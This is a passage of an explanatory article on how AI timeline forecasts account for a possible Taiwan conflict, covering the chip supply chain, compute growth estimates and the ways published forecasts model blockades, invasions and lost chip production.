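# Modeling a Taiwan conflict and other chip supply disruptions in AI timeline forecasts

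## How AI chips are made and why AI timelines depend on them

People who forecast when very capable AI will arrive usually assume that AI developers' computing power will keep growing fast. Most of the advanced chips behind that growth are made in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A blockade, an invasion or the loss of the chip factories would make that assumption false. Modeling a Taiwan conflict in an AI forecast means estimating how likely such a disruption is, how much computing power it would remove, and how long it would delay very capable AI. The same method applies to smaller shortages that aren't caused by war.

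An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a target capability, given as a date or a spread of dates. One common target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, define mainly as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of an industrial revolution. The forecast date depends heavily on the target. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

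Some timelines come from surveys like that one, and others from prediction markets or written scenarios. A chip shortage most directly affects compute-centric models. Compute means computing power, and AI compute here means the processing capacity available to train and run AI systems. In these models, the forecaster extends the trends in chip performance, hardware spending and training compute, and works out when they would reach the level the target seems to need.

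The method is appealing because compute has grown steadily. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper on what might follow AGI, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4x a year over the past decade. Better algorithms add to this growth by reaching the same result with less computation. Effective compute is the compute stock multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, and the paper gives a deliberately conservative estimate that it grows about 10x a year.

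*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how far a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures capability by the time horizon, the length of software task (in the time a skilled human needs) that an AI system completes half the time. In its model, compute improves AI directly, through training, and indirectly, through the experiments researchers run to find better algorithms. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028, the model predicts that AI able to do month-long tasks would arrive about four years later than if the old trend had continued.

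That result depends on experiments being the bottleneck in algorithmic research. Whitfill and colleagues rule out by assumption a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms fast enough with existing chips that a shortage of new ones would matter much less. In a modest test of the model, they compared small and large versions of two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that time horizon rose with training compute at a fairly constant rate, with some leveling off at the high end.

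### From design to data center

Making an AI chip begins with its design. Engineers at Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the United States, or at Huawei in China, specify the circuit and turn it into a physical layout with specialist software, most of it from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The engineers fit the layout to one manufacturing process, using design rules from the manufacturer, so a company cannot move a finished design to a different manufacturer without reworking it.

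Most chip designers own no factories and send their design files to a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers, usually 300 mm across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, develop the coating, and etch away the material it leaves exposed. This cycle repeats layer by layer, through hundreds of steps, until the wafer holds its transistors and the metal wiring between them. Printing the patterns for the most advanced chips requires extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells.

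Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research organization Epoch AI. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also run advanced fabs. Huawei lost much of its access to TSMC under US export controls and now relies on a separate manufacturing chain, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

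A processor also needs a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of memory dies (single pieces cut from a wafer) with vertical connections running through it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's supply. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip.

The next step, advanced packaging, joins processor dies and memory into one AI chip. TSMC does most of this work too, mainly in Taiwan. For Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, TSMC places the processor alongside six memory stacks on a slice of silicon that carries signals between them.

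Contract manufacturers then mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into servers. Several of the largest, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, are Taiwanese. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install the servers in data centers, where each chip draws around 1,000 watts and needs cooling and a fast network. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that it took about three months after receiving hardware to install it and start earning money from it, though it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year.

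None of these steps can replace another. Drawing on OECD work, Marciniak (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that making a semiconductor can take more than a thousand process steps and, for some circuits, as many as 500 specialized chemicals. One missing input can stop every step that depends on it. Spare memory in South Korea is of little use to an AI developer if no fab is making the processors to go with it.

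### Stock, production and the H100-equivalent

Forecasters usually add up chips of different makes in H100-equivalents (H100e), which express each chip's performance as a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates H100e by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. These ratings are based on chip specifications, and a chip may perform better or worse in use because of its memory speed or networking.

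The compute stock is all the AI chips installed and working at a given time. Production is the AI compute that new chips add in a year. The baseline path is how the stock would change over time with no disruption.

Suppose, for illustration, that the stock of AI compute is 1 at the start of a year and would normally grow 2.2x over the year, which requires producing 1.2. If a conflict halts all production on the first day, existing chips keep working but the 1.2 is never added. Developers end the year with the same compute they started with, which is 45% of what they expected.

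The stock is also young. With the stock growing 2.2x a year, chips less than a year old make up 55% of it, and chips less than two years old make up 79%. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its count, reasoning that rapid growth makes them a small part of the total. This is reasonable while production is growing, but in a long halt few new chips would replace those that fail, and a forecaster would have to start subtracting the failures.

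### Baseline growth

Many people in the field still start from Dean's (2025) *Compute Forecast*, the hardware supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, though it is now dated. It projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. That rate combines a 1.35x annual increase in chip performance per unit of area with a 1.65x annual increase in the total area of AI chips.

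| Year | Production in the year (million H100e) | Stock at year's end (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 4 |
| 2024 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 2025 | 11 | 18 |
| 2026 | 25 | 40 |
| 2027 | 60 | 100 |

These are Dean's rounded figures, with projections from 2025 on. In each projected year, production exceeds the stock at the start of that year.

The first of those projections held up well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two. Dean's 18 million falls within the range of 12 to 20 million, but most of Epoch AI's sales estimates are uncertain by roughly a factor of two, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

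Measured growth has since slowed. Using data to January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total capacity had grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. That period includes 2023, when sales surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. For 2024 onward, Epoch AI now finds that the capacity added each quarter grows about 2.5x a year, doubling every nine months. Some signs of a further slowdown within that period are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. The newest figure on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, from November 2026, shows compute capacity growing 2.6x in a year.

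The 2.5x figure is the growth rate of production, which differs slightly from the growth rate of the stock. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If the stock was 1 unit at the start of that year, production during the year was 2 units. Growing production 2.5x in 2026 would add 5 units and raise the stock from 3 to 8, or about 2.7x. When production growth slows, stock growth also slows, but with a lag.

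For later years, the main disagreement is about how sharply growth will slow. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, projects that annual growth will fall from 3.4x historically to around 2.2x today and 1.25x by 2031, mainly because the supply of EUV machines limits chip output. It projects that the world's AI data centers will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. The forecast draws heavily on the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, so it is not an independent check on Dean.

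The 1.25x may be growth in power, because Europe 2031 gives its totals in gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that computation per watt improves by roughly 40% a year for leading chips, so if power grows 1.25x, growth in H100e would be nearer 1.75x. Dean used the same number differently, for the growth of chip production after 2027 before accounting for better chips.

The estimated effect of a disruption depends on the growth rate a forecaster assumes. If a full year of production is lost, the stock of AI compute ends that year 55% below the baseline if the baseline grows 2.2x, but only 20% below if it grows 1.25x. If growth does slow, a conflict in the early 2030s might therefore reduce the world's AI compute by a smaller share than the same conflict would in 2027.

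Compute at the leading AI companies has grown faster than the world's total stock. OpenAI's compute grew around 4x a year through 2025. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development, also assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, which is 4x a year. That pace fits a leading developer better than the world stock. Companies can outgrow the world only by taking a larger share of its chips, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together already had 15–20% of operating compute at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 80% within five years. Well before then, their growth would depend on how many chips the world makes, and they could do little to offset a loss of production in Taiwan by taking a larger share.

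### Exogenous disruptions

An exogenous disruption is one whose cause lies outside the forecast model. Dean expects a slowdown after 2027 because AI chips will begin to run into the limits of wafer production, which he models, so that slowdown is not exogenous. The spending limit Epoch AI warns about is also internal to the forecast, since the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year in capital expenditure and cannot keep doubling it unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. A naval blockade cannot be predicted from wafer production or spending, so the forecaster has to get its probability, date and effect on production from other sources.

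In Whitfill and colleagues' web tool, a user enters any future path of compute and gets the matching path of AI time horizons. The calculation doesn't include the cause of a change in compute, so a war and an investment slump give the same result if they remove the same compute in the same years.

Whether a cause counts as exogenous depends on what the modeler includes in the model. Leaders in Beijing might act against Taiwan partly because AI had become so valuable, in which case AI progress would raise the odds of a conflict that would slow that progress. Treating the probability of conflict as independent of AI progress simplifies the model but leaves out this effect.

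## How published forecasts have handled a Taiwan conflict

Most published AI forecasts don't include a conflict over Taiwan. Of those that do, some multiply their final probability by a single factor to account for war, and others include an invasion or blockade in a scenario for the next few years. Very few estimate how much compute a conflict would remove.

### Forecasts that leave the conflict out

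The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) estimates when AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company, and how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. It starts from the time horizons that METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, has measured, and ties their growth to effective compute.

The model allows compute growth to slow for ordinary reasons, such as limits on chip production, investment and energy. The group now projects slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff than in its earlier model, which makes its forecast date for automated coding about a year later. The announcement doesn't mention Taiwan or war.

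Two of the forecasters then adjusted the model's output by judgment. Eli Lifland moved his median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo added about a year to the model's dates and left a 6% chance that AGI hasn't arrived by 2050. Some of that late probability may reflect the risk of war, but neither forecaster gives war a separate share in the announcement, so a reader couldn't work out how far either forecast should move if the odds of a conflict doubled. The original AI 2027 forecast of April 2025 included a subjective adjustment for geopolitics and the wider economy, which has the same drawback.

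Leaving out conflict matters most for the later dates. The group runs its simulations into the 2050s and beyond, which requires the strong assumption that chip supply will go thirty years without a major interruption. The group acknowledges that reality is more likely to depart from the model the further ahead it runs.

The AI Futures Project has updated its forecasts several times in 2026, and about three months after the December release it moved to shorter timelines. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI progress is running at about 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027, and states that the forecasts are "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". That condition clearly excludes a deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. It is less clear whether it excludes a war, because an invasion that destroyed the fabs would itself slow the fastest feasible pace. If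 the condition does exclude war, the published dates assume no interruptions, and anyone who wants an actual arrival date has to account separately for the chance and length of an interruption.

Epoch AI's figures for compute growth are trends fitted to past chip sales. No war stopped production in Taiwan during the years they cover, so extending them assumes that none will. In April 2026, after fighting between the United States, Israel and Iran had mostly closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* rated the risk to each part of the supply chain. About a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas normally passes through the strait, and Taiwan gets 30–40% of its electricity from gas. The report rates the risk to Gulf investment in AI as high and the risk to Asian fabs as low, partly because electricity cost TSMC less than 3% of its 2024 revenue.

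Epoch AI concludes that even a long closure probably wouldn't matter much for AI unless the war escalated dramatically. It also warns that spillover into other theaters could change this conclusion in ways it can't model. A conflict over Taiwan would be the most damaging spillover for chip supply. Epoch AI discloses that it leaves this conflict out, but its method of rating each input separately would also work for a war closer to the fabs.

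Whitfill and colleagues model a compute slowdown, but they base its size on OpenAI's spending plans. OpenAI presumably made those plans expecting to be able to buy chips. If a war cut off the chip supply but left OpenAI's budget intact, a forecast based on that budget would not account for the lost compute.

These choices matter because compute-based forecasts respond strongly to the compute path. Tom Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model originally forecast AGI in 2040, but compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that, with newer data, the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster progress in these inputs moved the forecast roughly a decade earlier, and a large loss of chip production could make such a forecast much later.

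*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a LessWrong post, criticizes AI timeline forecasts that don't mention a possible Taiwan conflict. It accepts that forecasters may reasonably leave outside shocks out of a model, but argues that they should say so clearly and, if the chance of such shocks is significant, ideally estimate it. Its main example is the AI Futures Project, whose final forecasts are meant to take everything into account but don't mention a conflict.

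The post's argument depends on timing. When many people expected AI to take off around 2027, an unrelated war had little time to happen first. Some of the AI 2027 forecasters now put their median date for superintelligence in the 2030s. In that time, China might act against Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, such as Xi Jinping's age or a wish to move before slower growth and a shrinking population weaken China relative to the United States. The author claims no expertise on China and concedes that readers confident of superintelligence before 2030 should give the argument less weight. The AI Futures Project's move to shorter timelines in early 2026 weakens the argument a little for the same reason.

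### A single factor for war

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives the most explicit numerical treatment of war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for a contest in which the funder Open Philanthropy asked how likely AGI was by 2043. Their target is demanding because it requires that, by 2043, AI can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and companies are already using it at scale.

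"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" splits its forecast into ten steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps succeed. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%. Repeating the exercise with a deadline of 2100 gives 41%.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| Find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | no longer needed |
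| Cut running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% |
| Invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% | 90% |
| Massively expand chip and power production | 46% | 99% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| Avoid delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| Avoid derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 98% |
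| **All steps** | **0.4%** | **41%** |
| **All steps with no risk from war** | **0.57%** | **45%** |

The last row isn't theirs. It sets the war step to 100% and keeps their other figures.

The 70% for war in the 2043 column combines two judgments. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders first estimate a 40% chance, mostly from a conflict over Taiwan, that a severe war breaks out by 2042 if the world is on course for transformative AGI. They start with other people's forecasts of a Chinese attack on Taiwan and of a global war, but lean toward lower figures, perhaps 30% and 10%, partly because their lifetimes of about 35 years have been fairly peaceful. They then raise the combined estimate to 40% because progress toward AGI would give rival powers more reason to fight and better weapons.

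Next they estimate a 75% chance that such a war would push transformative AGI past the deadline. The other 25% covers limited fighting, and wars that start when AGI is so close that the delay doesn't matter. The two figures multiply:

- chance that war derails the forecast: 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30
- chance that it doesn't: 1 − 0.30 = 0.70

They apply the same two-step calculation to particular wars. For an escalation of the war in Ukraine that draws in NATO, they multiply a 2% chance of escalation by a 25% chance that it is severe enough to delay AGI to get 0.5%. For a nuclear war between great powers, they multiply 10% by 70% to get 7%.

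This approach has an advantage over leaving the conflict out, because a critic can replace either number. For example, halving the estimated chance of a severe war to 20% would raise the war step to 85% and the final answer from 0.4% to about 0.49%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also allow for the possibility that AI progress makes war more likely.

Multiplying the probabilities is harder to justify, because each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, and one of those steps is a massive expansion of chip production. If that expansion has happened, a war that shut down most chip production probably hasn't, so the conditional probability of derailment by war should be lower. The paper partly concedes this in a footnote, which says that readers might prefer a different order, such as estimating the odds of expanding chip production assuming no derailment.

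### How a fixed deadline changes the answer

The 75% depends on the forecast's deadline, the end of 2042, as well as on the damage from a war. A two-year delay counts as derailment if AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2041, but not if it would have arrived in 2035. The forecast also treats arrival in 2044 and arrival in 2080 as the same failure.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that if transformative AGI comes within 20 years, it will most probably come near the end of that period, so even a short delay would often push it past 20 years. They say readers who expect AGI within 5 or 10 years may want to reduce the odds of derailment substantially.

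The 75% is consistent with delays of very different lengths. Consider two hypothetical cases in which a war starts before any of the possible arrival dates. If those dates are spread evenly over the last four years before the deadline, a three-year delay pushes 75% of them past it. If they are spread evenly over the last 12 years, it takes a nine-year delay. A forecaster therefore can't apply the 30% from this essay to a different deadline, or convert it into a number of years, without an estimate of the delay itself.

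In the 2100 version, the chance of avoiding derailment by war rises from 70% to 90%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reason that a war could stop AGI development for decades and still leave time to finish before 2100. War then matters only if it leaves the world permanently unable to build transformative AGI, or no longer interested in building it. The 2100 estimate is 41% with the war step and 45% without it, so including war cuts the probability by a tenth, compared with almost a third in the 2043 version. War still lowers the 2100 estimate by more percentage points, but only because the other steps already reduce the 2043 estimate to almost nothing.

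### The dispute over TSMC

One reader thought the essay gave TSMC too much weight. The reader argued that Samsung was only about one generation behind TSMC, and Intel perhaps two, and that Nvidia had recently used Samsung to make its leading graphics chips. The reader also asked how much of the war estimate came from losing TSMC and how much from the chance of an invasion growing into a global war.

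Sanders replied that they had assumed losing TSMC would delay transformative AI by a handful of years, not make it impossible, while Nvidia found capacity at another manufacturer and adapted its designs to that manufacturer's process. He gave two examples of why switching would be slow. In 2023, Nvidia would probably have lost a bidding war for Samsung's capacity to Apple, which was making about $10 billion in profit a month and would lose most of it without chips. By 2035, Nvidia might be so large that it was already using most of the capacity at both Samsung and TSMC, so it could not replace TSMC's production by moving to Samsung.

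Sanders added that if transformative AI was likely to come in the last 5 or 10 years before 2043, a delay of a few years might have a 50–50 chance of pushing it past that date. The reader accepted this, though the essay uses 75%. Using 50% instead raises the chance of avoiding derailment by war from 70% to 80%, and the final answer from 0.4% to 0.46%. The essay's figure may be higher because it also covers global nuclear war and the loss of AI researchers in cities such as London, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't give separate figures for losing TSMC and for a wider war.

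The reader was right that other companies can make advanced chips. The essay's stronger point is that their fabs would have no spare capacity, which would be true even if TSMC had no technical lead. Sanders's example of Apple outbidding Nvidia is outdated, though. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's gross margin at 70–75% and argues that AI chipmakers can pay far more than most competing buyers when inputs are scarce. In a shortage today, AI developers might secure a larger share of the remaining fabs' output than Sanders expected, but total output would still be small while Taiwan's fabs were offline.

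### Scenarios with an invasion or blockade

Other forecasts describe one possible sequence of events, with dates, and don't calculate a probability. AI 2027 is the best known. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, China's leaders in AI 2027's original timeline consider invading or blockading Taiwan only because of the American lead in compute. Dean's compute projections for the scenario include no loss of Taiwanese production.

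The same team also runs tabletop exercises, in which participants play out what might happen after the first part of the scenario. Most end with the development of superintelligence. The team reports that "sometimes Taiwan gets invaded" and that a few exercises escalate to a third world war. Readers can't turn "sometimes" into a probability without a count. The players also already know that the exercise is about a race to build AI.

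In several later scenarios, AI is still the cause of the fighting. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, the United States sabotages Chinese AI projects, and about a year of mutual sabotage escalates into a war fought with drones and robots. China wins because its industry, including its chip production, expands faster. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites another scenario in which China blockades Taiwan in 2034, and only in response to American cyberattacks on its AI development.

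*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* gives the invasion a different cause. China had always planned to invade, and it moves its plans forward by a year or two, to late 2026. The United States stays out, partly because trade disputes with Taiwan have soured relations. The invasion mostly succeeds, but TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory to keep China from taking it, which ends China's hope of a quick lead in compute.

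These stories show that the timing of a war depends heavily on China's motive. If China would attack only because the United States was winning the AI race, a war is most likely late in the forecast, when AI is already very capable and developers have a large stock of chips. But China might also attack for older political reasons, and then a war could come at any time, including years when developers still need many more chips than they have. A forecaster who considers only the AI race as a motive will place the disruption too late and underestimate how much it delays AI progress.

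*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* uses AI 2027's compute figures to estimate the effect of an invasion. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Its author assumes that an invasion would leave the United States and China with only the chips they make at home, about 10% or less of previous world production. American companies' share of new AI compute would fall from more than 90% to the equivalent of 5% to 7.5% of the earlier world total, cutting their supply of new chips by a factor of 12 to 18.

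The post then tests two assumptions about how the loss affects AI progress. One is that progress is proportional to compute. The other is that it depends on the square root of compute, so losing chips slows it less. Readers can change the invasion date or the size of the cut and rerun the simulation, which they can't do with a story.

The results deserve little weight. In the simulation, American production drops once and then grows at its old rate from the lower level, so the country never makes up the loss by building new fabs faster. Some of the dates are also inconsistent. The post places one outcome 41 months after May 2025, "or in December 2028", but that would be October 2028.

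The post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* imagines a war over Taiwan joining the wars in Ukraine and Iran. One commenter asks the AI 2027 team to revise its compute forecast to allow for China catching up with the United States in compute by cutting off the American supply from Taiwan. Another expects a war to delay both countries, because it would halt trade between them and might involve attacks on power grids.

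### Could a war make AI arrive sooner?

In most of these forecasts, a war delays AI progress, but governments at war also spend heavily on research. The United States built the atomic bomb in a few years during the Second World War, and a government that saw AI as a weapon might fund it on a similar scale. That extra money could outweigh the loss of chips.

*Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* is a question on a play-money prediction market. Its creator wanted to know which effect would be larger, the damage to the chip industry or the boost from military research. The market gave an 18% chance that a war would shorten timelines. The question resolves as not applicable if no war happens, so the 18% is conditional on a war and does not include the chance of one.

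The figure is weak evidence. The market involves only a few hundred units of play money. It would also measure a war's effect through the forecast of AGI's arrival date on the forecasting site Metaculus, provided the war starts before that question resolves. Metaculus forecasters may already allow for some chance of a war, in which case their date would move by less than the war's full effect. Other AI news in the same weeks would also move it. Even so, the few people who commented on the market mostly agreed with its direction. One thought a war would be too short for military spending to make up for chip supply problems, and another expected it to be catastrophic for the fabs.

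More money also can't buy chips that nobody is making, but a government could change who uses the existing ones. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* assumes that American leaders might give the leading company its rivals' compute after an invasion, which would multiply that company's compute by 2.5. The post assumes the company's compute normally grows 3.4x a year, so the transfer is worth about nine months of growth. It can happen only once, and the company would still receive far fewer new chips afterward.

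A crash program could therefore bring a milestone forward if the leading company was already within a year or so of it. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers a similar case, in which leaders recognize AI's importance during the fighting and start secret projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It also predicts attacks on fabs and data centers in that case, and says the two sides might sabotage each other enough to delay AGI significantly.

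If the milestone is further away, the outcome depends on how much researchers can achieve with the chips they already have. If experiments are the bottleneck, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, military funding without new chips would add little. In a software-only singularity, wartime funding might speed up AI even with Taiwan's fabs closed.

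## Defining the disruption and the production it removes

"A Taiwan conflict" could mean a month of ship inspections or a missile strike on the fabs. A forecaster has to turn the phrase into numbers before a compute model can use it. Five inputs cover most of what matters:

- the share of world production lost
- how long production stays at that reduced level
- how quickly output climbs back once the fabs restart
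- the share of installed chips that the conflict destroys or takes away from AI developers
- the change in spending on chips and new fabs

The share lost depends on three quantities. Let T be the share of AI chip production that needs Taiwan for at least one step, and x the fraction of that production that stops. Let m be the change in output at the producers who don't need Taiwan, so that m = 1 means no change and m = 2 means they double their output of AI chips. Then:

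share lost = 1 − [T × (1 − x) + (1 − T) × m]

If Taiwan handles 90% of production, all of it stops, and nobody else increases output, the world loses 90%. If the other producers double their AI output, the loss is 80%.

Fighting that ends in weeks might leave the fabs idle for years. The outage can also start later than the fighting. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the processor dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. If wafers and chemicals stopped arriving while cargo planes still left Taiwan, chips already in progress could keep shipping for up to four months. If the planes stopped too, shipments would end that day. After a restart from an empty production line, the first new chips would take about 16 weeks to ship.

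In a short disruption, some chips are delayed rather than lost. Fabs might keep working through a few weeks of port closures and ship the backlog afterward, so a forecaster who counts those chips as lost will overstate the damage.

The simplest way to model recovery is an immediate return to normal output, which suits a brief closure of undamaged fabs. After a long closure, engineers would need months or years to restore the old output, and a linear ramp is a reasonable default. Even then, output would be below the baseline, which would have kept growing. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chair and chief executive, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company was building 13 leading-edge and advanced packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years. A conflict could stop that planned growth as well as current output.

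Most installed AI chips are in data centers far from Taiwan, so a war confined to the island would destroy few of them. More would be lost if the fighting spread to data centers. Governments could also take over chips without damaging them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that a war effort might redirect compute away from AGI research, which would affect an AI developer in much the same way as losing the chips.

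The disruption could lower or raise investment. The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates that a blockade would cost the world economy $2.7 trillion and a full-scale conflict $10 trillion. Losses that large would shrink AI chip buyers' budgets. But the institute also expects the loss of Taiwan's fabs to push the United States, Europe, South Korea and Japan to build their own faster. Smaller budgets would barely affect production while chips are scarce, because buyers would still take everything the surviving fabs could make. Budgets would matter more later, when there were new fabs to pay for.

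### How each kind of conflict would stop the fabs

A fab stops when it can't ship its chips or get fuel or materials, when its staff leave, or when someone damages it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote Mark Liu, a former chair of TSMC, as saying "Nobody can control TSMC by force." Liu explained that the fabs depend on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, engineering software and diagnosis, so an invasion would leave them inoperable.

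Liu had a reason to be emphatic, since TSMC benefits if China believes that an invasion would gain it nothing. But his account is plausible, because one missing input can stop chip production. A blockade would cut many of the same connections even without an invasion.

In a customs quarantine, Chinese coast guard and customs officers would inspect ships and aircraft bound for Taiwan and describe the inspections as law enforcement. The fabs would keep their power and staff. Output would fall if inspectors delayed a chemical or spare part for long enough, or if shipping companies and insurers avoided Taiwan. Officials could also let food and fuel through while holding back finished AI chips bound for the United States.

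China would have reason to keep a quarantine mild because it still receives more than half of Taiwan's chip exports, according to Vision of Humanity. But US export controls keep most of the best AI chips out of that trade, so a quarantine aimed only at AI chips would hurt China much less than one that stopped all chips. A forecaster should therefore use a small middle estimate for the production lost to a quarantine and a high estimate several times larger.

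A blockade would stop most sea and air traffic. Exports would end almost at once, and the fabs would then run down their stocks of chemicals and parts. Electricity would also run short, because Taiwan gets much of its power from gas, which arrives by ship and is hard to store for long. The government would have to ration power, and the usual argument for giving the fabs priority, that they earn so much from exports, is weaker when the exports can't leave.

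The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates that Taiwan's economy would shrink by nearly 40% in the first year of a blockade. Chip fabs would probably do worse, because they rely on foreign suppliers and customers, while many other businesses serve people on the island. So 40% is better used as a low estimate of Taiwan's lost chip output than as a middle one. If the blockade ended within a few months, production could recover fairly quickly, because the buildings, machines and most of the staff would still be there. The longer it lasted, the more engineers would leave and the more maintenance the machines would miss.

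An invasion might leave the fabs standing but unable to run. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason judge targeted sabotage a more credible way than demolition for Taiwan to keep its chip industry out of Chinese hands. Staff could alter the photomasks, the patterned plates that carry a circuit design onto the wafer, or contaminate the mirrors and lasers inside the EUV machines. Chen Ming-tong, who headed Taiwan's National Security Bureau, hinted at something similar when he said that even if China got hold of the golden hen, it wouldn't be able to lay golden eggs.

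Sabotage would be difficult to time, because doing it at the start of an invasion would hurt Taiwan if it went on to win, but Chinese troops might prevent it at the end. Yadav and Reason add that the government may not control the decision, since engineers inside the fabs could disable equipment on their own. A forecaster should therefore expect some sabotage even if Taiwan's leaders decide against it, and even if the invasion fails.

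Staff might also leave. Yadav and Reason consider whether a smaller group with rare skills could be evacuated to Japan or South Korea, since TSMC's whole staff, then about 73,000 people, would be too many to move during a war. There might be time for this, because China may struggle to win quickly if Taiwan keeps resisting, a view for which they cite a 2023 report by Cancian and colleagues on war games of an invasion. Even so, they think an evacuation is unlikely. They also doubt that everyone who left would return, which would slow the recovery of production even if Taiwan won.

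Foreign suppliers could stop the fabs without anyone in Taiwan doing anything. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list neon gas, tool parts and technical support among the inputs that could run out, and note that suppliers might remotely disable the software in their machines. They think China could rebuild the supply chains, but only after years.

China might get some output sooner. Yadav and Reason describe a case in which China takes the fabs and redirects their production, which would require skilled staff to keep working and foreign inputs to keep arriving. They also doubt that countries could sustain sanctions for long against an economy as large as China's, and note that Turkey and Saudi Arabia, among others, never joined the sanctions on Russia. Chips from a partial restart would count toward world production, but American developers probably couldn't buy them.

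The fabs could also be destroyed, with or without an invasion. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, written in early 2026, argues that China could easily destroy them with missiles without landing troops. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add other possible causes, including accidents during the fighting, sabotage by the United States, and sabotage by China itself if other countries tried to retake the island.

Demolition by Taiwan is less likely. Yadav and Reason argue that threatening it would do little to deter Beijing, which cares about Taiwan mainly for political reasons. Carrying it out could damage morale and give the United States one less reason to help.

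A few hits would be enough to remove most AI chip production. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that TSMC makes most AI chips on versions of its 5-nanometer process, and that probably only two or three plants support it. (Names like "5-nanometer" label generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer ones.)

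Bombing fabs would remove about as much production in the first year as sabotaging them. After that, bombing would remove more, because the owners would have to replace the buildings and all the machines as well as the missing parts and people.

### How much production passes through Taiwan

The most familiar figure for Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip manufacturing is 92%. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, still uses it, citing older work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the same figure and date it to 2019, before TSMC built its Arizona fabs. The figure covers all advanced chips, most of which were unrelated to AI at the time.

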